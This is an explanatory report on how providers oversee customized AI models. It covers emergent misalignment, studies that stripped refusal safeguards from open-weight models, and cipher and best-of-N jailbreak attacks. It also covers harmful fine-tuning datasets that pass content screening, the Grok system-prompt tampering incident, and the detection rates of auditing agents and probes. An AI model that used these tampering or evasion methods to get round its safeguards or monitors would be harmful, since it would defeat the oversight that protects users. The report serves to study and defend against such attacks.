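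Zhang and colleagues also found that they could partly predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be from the original model's internal activity. They recorded this activity as the original model read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. If this holds up, a developer could work out in advance which questions are most likely to produce misaligned answers and test those first. For now, Zhang and colleagues describe some of these signals only as potential signals.

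Researchers also have some evidence about the cause. Several teams have found patterns of internal activity that become stronger during the harmful training and then affect answers on unrelated subjects. One team called the pattern it found a "toxic persona". Suppressing such patterns substantially reduces misalignment, but it requires access to the model's inner workings, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

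### Removing safeguards on purpose

Some people who customize models want one that doesn't refuse requests. On August 25, 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* announced that an international team had defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models it tested. The university carried out the study, *TamperBench*, with the nonprofit FAR.AI and other institutions.

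Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways and measured how far it then complied with harmful requests. They only counted versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that can no longer answer properly is of little use to an attacker. On a compliance scale from 0 to 1, the most compliant version of every model scored above 0.74. Harmless fine-tuning also increased compliance, but by less. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after deliberate tampering.

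The university called these 21 of the most popular open-weight models, which overstates their variety. Five are versions of the same Llama 3 model with defenses added by researchers, and none of the 21 has more than about 8 billion weights. Still, preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results. Including the five defended models also strengthens the finding in one respect, because their defenses were supposed to resist this. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with TAR got only about 18% on the general knowledge test, while the undefended one got about 45%.

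### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The study tested only safeguards that train a model to refuse. A model trained this way still contains the information it withholds, and further training can bring that information back out. The main alternative is to keep the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that neither the base model nor its variants learn it. If this works, the developer has less need to know who is modifying the model.

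In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea for biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some with a filter and some without. They listed terms common in biology texts with dangerous applications, and software flagged any document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those that looked harmless, so that phase lost about 5% of its documents instead of 9%. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

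The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also showed substantial resistance to tampering when the team trained them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after the main training failed more than ten times sooner.

The result has limits. The models were small and deliberately basic, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the test questions correctly. Three hundred million tokens is a lot of specialist text to collect, but training a model of similar size on it would cost only about $130 at Tinker's July 2026 price. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. A second safeguard helped with that, but no defense held when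 the researchers combined their attacks.

The Chinese company Moonshot has since tried filtering on a far larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than the previous model, Kimi K3, which scored 33%. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

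The timing of the filtering may partly explain this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. If so, Moonshot was filtering what it added to a model that already contained whatever information about hacking K3 had, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start.

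The subject probably matters too. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is in specialist texts that a chatbot for a bank or a clinic doesn't need. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which most buyers of such a model want. A developer can delete descriptions of attacks, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs will also be good at finding ones to exploit. The 81% is also only the score of the model that Moonshot released, and someone who trains it further on hacking may get a higher one.

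Filtering is even less useful against emergent misalignment. One misaligned model in Betley's experiments suggested that a bored user try taking expired medicine. A model has to know that expired medicine can be dangerous in order to warn people about it, so a developer can't solve the problem by leaving that knowledge out.

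## What providers see when customers customize by prompt

A company that customizes a hosted model by prompt has to send its instructions to the provider with every request. The provider can therefore see much of this customization, at least while the model is producing an answer.

### What one request contains

Suppose a bank runs its website chatbot on a hosted model, and a customer asks whether she can skip a mortgage payment. The bank's software sends the provider her question, the system prompt, the conversation so far, any passages it has found in the bank's documents, and a list of tools the model may use. The request also includes a key that identifies the bank's account, and perhaps a code that stands for the customer.

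The provider learns much less about the product around the model. The system prompt may describe a mortgage assistant, but the provider can't check the bank's description from the request. The provider also doesn't know whether the answer goes straight to the customer, to a clerk who corrects it first, or to a program that acts on it immediately. It doesn't know who the bank's users are or whether the customer followed the advice. A government register of apps could record some of this.

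Prompts are also easier to change than weights. When a customer uses a provider's fine-tuning service, the provider can check the training data before the variant goes live, but a customer can rewrite a system prompt between requests.

### Telling one user from another

An account may belong to a single programmer or to a bank with a million customers. If the provider sees only the account, it can't distinguish one person who sends 300 requests from 300 people who send one each. This matters because some misuse becomes apparent only over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

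OpenAI therefore asks deployers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a string that stands for one end user and stays the same over time. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells deployers to create it by hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a jumble of characters. The same address always produces the same jumble, so OpenAI can connect a user's requests without receiving the address. The anonymity is imperfect because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match, but in normal use only the bank knows which customer an identifier belongs to.

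OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. They also don't carry over between its interfaces or sessions, so if the bank uses one interface for text and another for voice, it has to send the same identifier to both, or one customer will look like two. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests a session ID, which won't help much if the person returns in a new session.

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* similarly lets deployers choose whether to pass on user IDs and asks them to hash any they send. It also advises them to store an ID for each request so they can find offending material in their own systems.

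### From a warning to a ban

Sending identifiers protects deployers, because without them OpenAI can cut off all their users at once. OpenAI says it introduced a classifier with GPT-5 that sorts requests by risk. If the classifier repeatedly rates an organization's requests as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model.

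With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one person instead. It may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and it blocks the identifier when it is highly confident of a violation. It currently cannot unblock an identifier. The deployer still has to stop the blocked person from opening a new account and getting a new identifier.

That procedure currently covers suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar one for hacking, in which the company temporarily suspends access. If it has identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organization. OpenAI acknowledges that the system will sometimes flag legitimate security research.

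None of this is likely to catch a mortgage chatbot that gives bad advice. The classifiers look for dangerous requests from users, while a badly customized model can give harmful answers to innocent questions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a newer system that comes closer. It checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it does something consequential, such as deleting data or sending sensitive files. The system can stop some conversations, but it runs in the background, so the agent may already have deleted the data. It also doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's main interfaces.

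### How much providers keep

To find patterns across requests, a provider has to keep the requests for a while. The table gives published terms from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google Cloud.

| Service | What it keeps for monitoring | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days |
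| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and responses | 55 days |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts, if a classifier finds suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

The exceptions are large. OpenAI approves some customers for zero retention. Google exempts customers with a Google Cloud master agreement from prompt logging for most of its own models. These customers are probably mainly big companies, so some of the most widely used apps probably get the least scrutiny.

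Zero retention doesn't turn off the automated checks, and OpenAI may still reject a request that looks like hacking. But a deployer that uses OpenAI's agent monitoring may receive an alert with no reason given, and would then have to use its own records to work out what went wrong.

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, it is harder to tell what the model's provider sees. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google Cloud requires customers to let it share their prompts and responses with Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that these customers' retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data there, but a customer would have to ask whether it does.

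Some deployers also send their traffic through a gateway, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that can switch to another provider partway through if necessary. The gateway forwards a deployer's user identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but Google is not listed. Even with an identifier, each provider sees only the requests that reach it. If Houze's imaginary attacker asked an OpenAI model the first question and a Claude model the second, neither company would see the connection.

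### The privacy objection

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day rule. They had often promised their own clients that nobody else would hold the clients' data. The article adds that the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model, because that would have exposed its private questions.

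Stored data can also reach people whom neither the provider nor the customer intended to see it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had already erased, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. This part of the objection is the hardest to answer, since promises about staff access don't protect logs from a court.

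Anthropic replies that some attacks can't be detected by examining each request separately. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

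Both companies have since offered a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records are kept in the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer can choose to encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for patterns and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works in much the same way, except that OpenAI also receives a short signal with the type and severity of the problem, which it can use to decide whether to cut off access.

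The DeepLearning.AI article objects that the provider's software still has to unlock and read the data, even if no employee does. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Its staff may then read flagged content in cases of severe risk.

The compromise should work well for a bank worried about a stolen password or a rogue employee. It is less reassuring if the customer itself is misusing the model, because Anthropic's system sends the warnings to that customer. OpenAI's signal is better suited to that case.

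### Stored prompts

OpenAI used to let customers store a prompt on its servers, so a request contained only the prompt's ID, its version number and details to fill in, such as a customer's name. OpenAI told customers to move their stored prompts into their own code. It set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for this feature and for Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents.

The text still reaches OpenAI with each request, so a classifier can still check all of it. But OpenAI loses the stored prompt, which gave it a lasting copy of the instructions, a number for each version and a clear division between the fixed text and the details. With stored prompts, it could in principle have looked up what changed between versions 2 and 3 and which requests used each. OpenAI's *Prompting* now advises customers to keep that history in their own version control. OpenAI could reconstruct some of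 it by comparing logged requests, but the logs normally last only 30 days, and there are none for zero-retention customers.

Stored prompts were optional, so they never amounted to a register of variants. Tracking doesn't seem to have influenced OpenAI's decision to deprecate them. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one customer complained that OpenAI hadn't really explained the decision and was pushing more and more work into customers' code.

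### Custom GPTs

OpenAI can see the whole configuration of a custom GPT, a chatbot that someone builds inside ChatGPT by writing instructions, uploading files and connecting outside services. OpenAI reviews custom GPTs before they appear in its GPT Store, where users can see a description but not the instructions.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how well that review works. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" and found 782 GPTs they could evaluate. A language model wrote five direct requests for each GPT, and another judged the answers against OpenAI's usage policies. A GPT failed if any of its answers violated those policies.

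By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs failed, or 58.7%. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. These figures don't describe the store as a whole, because the researchers searched for GPTs in areas where they expected trouble.

Customization made surprisingly little difference to the overall failure rate. The team was able to repeat 688 of the tests on plain GPT-4, which failed 362 of them, compared with 382 for the custom GPTs. One popular GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, wrote a complete university essay on request, much as the base model would have. Some romantic GPTs behaved differently from the base model, adopting a partner's persona or linking to other companies' chatbots.

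The whole evaluation cost $10.06, so expense is not a good reason to skip checking. Rodriguez and colleagues sent OpenAI their evidence, and five days later the company directed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time. After another two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store.

*Unsafe by design* tested 14,904 custom GPTs against seven threats, including attempts to extract their instructions, and found that over 95% lacked adequate protection. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* examined 5,286 GPTs that send data to outside services. About 35% of the data fields let the GPTs share sensitive or identifying information, but only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed what the GPTs collected. OpenAI can see the data these GPTs send out, but not how the recipients use it.

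### What deployers disclose

Deployers could fill some of these gaps by publishing their own test results. Few do, judging by *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 prominent agents and is based on public information and correspondence with their developers. Nearly all of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer might assume that the model's safety tests also cover the agent.

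Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 AI agents studied have no disclosed internal safety results and 23 have no information on outside testing. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the researchers tried to fill in 1,350 entries, 45 for each agent, and found nothing public for 198. Gaps are much more common in the safety entries, where the *2025 AI Agent Index* has no public information for 135 of 240. Only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself.

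Some of these companies may test their agents and keep the results private. But the index covers well-known products as of the end of 2025, and a small firm with a chatbot probably publishes even less.

### Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people's posts on the social network X, where it has a very large audience. On May 14, 2025, after a change to its system prompt, it began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions.

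xAI explained two days later that someone had modified the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. In the statement, which IT-Online quotes, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that whoever made it had got around xAI's review process, and that xAI did not name the person. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

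xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and inviting comments on every change. It also promised constant monitoring and new measures to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports.

xAI trains Grok, hosts it and runs the product, so it could see everything, and the change still went live. A provider whose customer made the same edit would receive it as a few more lines of text from a paying account. It would have little reason to look unless a classifier objected or someone complained.

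Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot suspicious instructions and compare versions. But they have to trust that the published text is the one in use, and an employee who bypasses review to change the prompt might not update the public copy.

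## How fine-tuning services are monitored

Fine-tuning gives a provider more to inspect than prompting does. The provider receives a file of examples, trains the model and hosts the result, so it can check for harm at each step. OpenAI and Microsoft do this, but their checks mostly catch obviously harmful content. In a 2025 study, an AI agent built to detect less obvious harm still missed harmful models almost half the time.

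### Screening the examples

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how software scans a customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If the scan finds material above a set level of severity, the job fails. The customer isn't charged and gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change these limits, even if Microsoft has let them loosen the filters on the models they run.

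OpenAI screens training files too. According to an error message that a customer posted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a rejected file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to create a model that would violate them. The words "too many" imply that a few bad examples are acceptable, but the message doesn't state a limit.

A dataset can be harmful as a whole even if no single example in it is. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flags harmful text, on eight datasets that each produce a harmful model. The tool flagged examples in only two. The researchers had adapted both from HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset in which the tool flags 10.75% of examples. In one of the two, none of the flagged examples, which included a musing on why people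 fear death, belonged to the harmful part.

The public tool may be more lenient than OpenAI's internal screening. However, the researchers trained all eight harmful models through OpenAI's service, so the datasets got past that screening too.

### Testing the finished model

When a fine-tuning job ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including threats, hate, sexual content, instructions for self-harm, help with illegal acts, propaganda and sensitive data. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists all 13 but doesn't give the pass threshold for each category or the number of test questions. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible, so the customer can change the data and try again. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs such checks on all fine-tuned models.

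Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content, using the same four categories as for the training data. A model that fails too often can't be deployed, and the customer doesn't pay for the training. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft runs its safety evaluations before letting them use the partly trained model.

Both companies can enforce the result because they keep the weights. A customer whose model fails has no copy to run elsewhere.

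The choice of categories matters. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data in 2023, the models became most compliant with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Microsoft's four categories, as the company described them in 2025, include none of these. OpenAI's categories for illegal acts and propaganda cover more of them. Neither company's list includes ordinary incompetence, such as bad mortgage advice, and OpenAI tells customers to run tests for their own uses.

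A fixed set of questions also misses models that behave badly only in particular circumstances. Egler and colleagues gave their eight models a standard set of harmful requests, and many looked fairly safe. The same models gave far more harmful answers when the questions resembled their training data. A fixed set of questions can also miss emergent misalignment.

When Microsoft evaluates a fine-tuned model, it doesn't store the training data as part of the evaluation and records only whether the model is deployable. If the model causes problems six months later, investigators can't tell from that record how close it came to failing.

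### Watching the variant in use

Tests can't cover everything that real users ask, so providers monitor hosted fine-tuned models in much the same way as ordinary models, including through any safety identifiers that the deployer sends. Microsoft, for example, filters prompts and answers in real time for both base and fine-tuned models on its service, and its code of conduct prohibits the same uses for both.

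Microsoft separately looks for patterns of abuse across requests. Some large customers can apply to change this monitoring, for example to keep Microsoft staff from reading their data. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review.

Monitoring during use lets the provider see the questions people actually ask, but by the time a pattern is clear, some users have already received the answers. Egler and colleagues designed their audit to stop harmful models before release, though they note that monitoring during use might improve the results.

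### Unexplained rejections

Strict checks also cause problems for legitimate customers. In the thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an OpenAI customer describes running every line of a training file through the public moderation tool. The tool flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI rejected the file as unsafe. The customer asked whether the real check was stricter or added up small risks across the whole file. The only reply came from another customer with the same problem.

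*Fine-tuning blocked* describes a customer who trained GPT-3.5 on a dataset without difficulty, but whose same data OpenAI later rejected for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model. Another customer complained that OpenAI blocked a dataset a month after they had invested time and money in it.

The test after training can be just as confusing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an old job with the same data, random seed and settings. The first model had passed OpenAI's test, but the second failed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this in future, which suggests the fault was OpenAI's.

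Some customers need training examples that a content scan will flag. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a classifier that had to learn from violent examples, but Microsoft had rejected its training data for violence. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organization to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission didn't extend to training.

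These are only a few complaints about datasets nobody else can inspect, and some of the rejections may have been correct. But the complaints do show that a customer can follow the instructions and check the data and still not learn what to fix. OpenAI may be vague on purpose, since a precise explanation would also help someone trying to get a harmful file through. Some rejections may also be due to chance. In the Canadian experiments by Fraser and colleagues, variants that differed only in their random seed got clearly different safety scores, so a model near a threshold might fail on one run and pass on the next.

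### An AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

To check a fine-tuning job as a whole, Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent investigated for as long as it chose, then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10, where 9 or 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. The researchers chose it over Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, because Opus's own safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material. The agent could:

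- read individual training examples, or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model
- ask both models the same question and compare the answers
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the same set that Qi and colleagues used
- tailor the benchmark to the job, for instance by adding a system prompt from the training data
- write and run its own code

In a typical successful audit, the agent read some examples, noticed a pattern and wrote questions to match it. In one audit, it gave both models a system prompt from the training data and asked for an email to steal people's passwords. The original model refused, and the fine-tuned one wrote the email.

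The test set contained 13 models, all fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Eight were harmful and reproduced attacks from earlier research, including training on the insecure-code dataset that led to emergent misalignment. The five harmless models were meant to be difficult cases and were trained on two general collections of instructions and answers, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

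The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, and the whole study involved over 1,400 audits. The table shows how often the agent detected the harm when auditing harmful models, at three false positive rates. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer harmless models but also misses more harmful ones.

| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
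|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, almost three times as many as with the standard benchmark alone. It caught each of the eight at least some of the time. The hardest to detect was a model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model, because the data contained no visible sign of harm.

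In the second row, an agent that could question both the original and the fine-tuned model, but not see the training data, detected almost nothing. This should worry anyone who hopes to inspect variants from outside. A buyer or regulator with access only to the finished chatbot is in an even weaker position, because they can't compare it with the original model.

Several audits of the same job can make up for some of one agent's mistakes. In another version, ten agents investigated separately, and an eleventh read their reports and did its own checks. Using only the training data and questions to the models, this group detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false positives. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

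An audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, which is little compared with the $120 average for the researchers' fine-tuning jobs. But the small job priced earlier costs only $0.88 on Tinker for Qwen3-8B, so one audit would more than double the price, and a group of eleven would multiply it several times over.

Some of the agent's mistakes were understandable. It gave the protein model high risk scores because it misjudged the training data as containing false medical information. The Kashmiri model did sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very coherent or useful. Egler and colleagues point out that a skilled enough auditor can get harmful answers out of almost any model, so the agent has to decide whether the fine-tuning or the questions caused them.

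Egler and colleagues don't consider the agent ready for commercial use, because attackers could still often evade it. They tried to distract it and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model by now. A newer one might do better, although the comparison with Opus shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily a more useful auditor.

### What the error rates mean at scale

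Even with a 1% false positive rate, most alerts would be false if harmful jobs are rare, as they probably are. Suppose a service runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are harmful. At its best rates, the agent would catch about 56 of the harmful jobs and miss 44. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, or 999. Of the roughly 1,055 alerts, about one in 19 would be for a harmful job.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are, which nobody outside the services can easily know. If 10 in 100,000 jobs were harmful, about one alert in 179 would be correct, compared with more than one in three if 1,000 were harmful.

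An alert is still useful as a reason for closer review. Before the audit, a reviewer would have had to open about 1,000 jobs to find a harmful one, and afterwards only 19. At half an hour per review, checking all the alerts would take about 530 hours, which a large company could manage. Automatically blocking every flagged job would be much harder to justify, because the service would turn away 999 legitimate customers to stop 56 harmful jobs.

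The 1% false positive rate is also very uncertain. The agent audited five harmless models 20 times each and wrongly flagged a model in one of those 100 audits. Even if the audits were independent, one error would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At 5.4%, the service would get nearly 5,400 false alerts, and only about one alert in 97 would be right.

The audits weren't really independent, because auditing the same model 20 times reveals little about other customers' models. Suppose one harmless job in ten had some feature that reliably made the agent raise a false alarm. Five harmless jobs chosen at random would include none of that kind 59% of the time. The researchers also chose the threshold, a score of 9, using the same audits they used to measure the error rate. A threshold chosen that way usually does a little worse on new cases.

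When the auditing agent had every tool except the ability to run code, it detected 59.5% of the harmful models at a 5% false positive rate but only 4.2% at a 1% rate, because harmless models got very high scores in a handful of audits.

The 1% may be too pessimistic because the five harmless models were deliberately difficult cases, and most companies don't fine-tune models on insecure code or Kashmiri. A service could check this by auditing a few thousand of its own past jobs and having people review the alerts, but it would still need another way to estimate how many harmful jobs the agent had missed.

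### Reading a model's internal activity

A provider that holds the weights can also examine a model's internal activity as it processes a request. Each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number in one layer's list by a learned factor, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the request is harmful. Researchers train the probe by running requests they have labeled harmful or harmless through the model and adjusting the factors until the probe can distinguish the two kinds.

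*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tested such a probe on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. It covered one family of attacks, in which the harmful content is written in cipher. OpenAI's moderation tool detected almost none of this content. A separate language model, told to look for coded messages, caught between 46% and 100% of it, depending on the cipher. The probe's accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 100% and averaged above 99%.

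The probe also worked on variants and codes that were not in its training data. A service with thousands of customers might therefore be able to train one probe for a base model and use it on many of that model's variants. A probe adds very little computation, since the model already produces the internal numbers that the probe reads.

The 99% isn't comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the probe checks one request at a time while the variant is in use and the agent checks a whole fine-tuning job before release. Youstra and colleagues also tested the probe on only one kind of attack, while the agent was tested on several. They didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and adapted, and they recommend using their benchmark alongside other safety evaluations.

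Newer methods compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *CANARY* (2026), from the software company Intuit, looks for signs of contaminated training data in the model's internal activity. Unlike the usual techniques, it doesn't need people to label harmful and harmless examples first.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) introduces a method that compares how training changed a model's weights with a collection of changes from earlier training runs. The paper measures success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. When 5% of the training encouraged the model to comply with harmful requests, the method scored 0.995. In the same paper's comparisons, *CANARY* scored between 0.66 and 0.73.

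In one experiment especially relevant to customers like Ayala, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same requests in the same order, but taught one to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. The method distinguished the two models almost perfectly. A scan that reacts to violent words in the requests might reject both datasets, including the one that makes the model safer.

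A high AUROC doesn't solve the problem of rare harmful jobs, because it averages over all possible thresholds, while a service has to pick one that produces a manageable number of false alerts. The newer method's AUROC of 0.995 is much higher than the 0.811 of the auditing agent with all its tools, but the two studies used different models and attacks. Only a test on the same jobs would show how much better the newer method is.

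*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) is aimed at inspectors who have neither the weights nor the training data. It sends the same prompts to the base model and the variant, then compares their next-word probabilities to try to work out which task someone has corrupted. The inspector needs a list of possible tasks in advance, and the main experiments assume that the corrupted one is on it. This could work for a bank testing a supplier's mortgage assistant, since the bank knows roughly what the assistant is for. It would be harder for a regulator examining a model with no stated purpose.

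### OpenAI stops offering fine-tuning

OpenAI will soon have very little to check, because it has nearly finished winding down self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new users on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organizations that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Everyone else will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027.

Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o will shut down with their base models on January 14, 2027, so a model trained at the last moment will run for little more than a week. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but they have to arrange this with its sales team.

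OpenAI also planned to close its Evals tools on November 30, 2026, more than a month before the last fine-tuning jobs. Its fine-tuning guide recommends these tools for testing models. OpenAI now directs customers to another product, Promptfoo.

The dates are set, but the effect on oversight can only be inferred. OpenAI will no longer see customers' training data or be able to block a bad variant before release. It will also have fewer variants to worry about, because nobody will be able to use the self-serve platform to weaken its models' safeguards. The overall effect on safety depends on what the customers do next.

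### Where the customers can go

Many customers will probably switch to prompting a newer OpenAI model, as the company suggests. OpenAI then has no training file to scan and no new model to test, so it has to rely on monitoring their requests.

Microsoft offers the closest substitute, but only to customers who joined in time. In February 2026, davevoutila invited OpenAI's customers to bring their data to Microsoft's service and gave them until March 31 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o there. That deadline had passed when OpenAI announced the closure of its own fine-tuning service in May. According to a June schedule from Microsoft, new customers could fine-tune GPT-4.1 until the base model retired on October 14, 2026. Existing customers can continue fine-tuning it until at least April 2027 and run their models until October 2027.

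If Microsoft kept to that schedule, it is now too late for OpenAI customers who haven't moved. Those who did move still face checks on their data and finished models. Microsoft's service can also tune open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi, but its description of the safety evaluation covers only OpenAI models, so Llama and Phi may not go through the same tests.

Customers can also fine-tune Gemini through Google or Claude through Amazon. Sawers names both alternatives but doesn't describe how either company checks fine-tuning jobs. Both companies host the models they tune, so they could run the same kinds of checks as OpenAI and Microsoft.

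Services that tune open-weight models have also seen an opportunity. Two days after OpenAI's notice, Fireworks AI (2026) warned on social media that "building on a closed platform means renting your intelligence". Thinking Machines, Together AI and Fireworks AI all receive the customer's data and train the model on machines they control, so they could screen files and test the results, though this doesn't establish how far they do. Thinking Machines at least knows about the problem, since Schulman, who co-wrote the auditing study, works there.

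Even a careful fine-tuning service has less control if customers can download their models. It can refuse to train on a suspicious file or to host a model that fails a test, but a customer who already has the weights can still use the model. To prevent this, the service would have to finish the test before handing over the weights.

A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machine faces no outside check. People who want a harmful model already had this cheap option, so OpenAI's decision probably changes little for them. It may matter more to a well-meaning company that moves its training in-house. OpenAI would have tested the finished model for weakened refusals, but now the company has to know that fine-tuning can weaken them and test for it.

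## How model-sharing platforms record derivatives

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machine can keep the result private. If it publishes the model, it may well do so on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from. Hugging Face then links the two, so anyone can look up a model's recorded parents and descendants.

### The parent field

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a page that holds its files. The uploader can add a model card, which describes the model and starts with a few lines that software can read. In the line labeled base_model, the uploader can name the parent, the model from which this one was derived. The repository also gets a tag that names the parent and can show how the uploader changed it, such as by fine-tuning. A merged model can have several parents.

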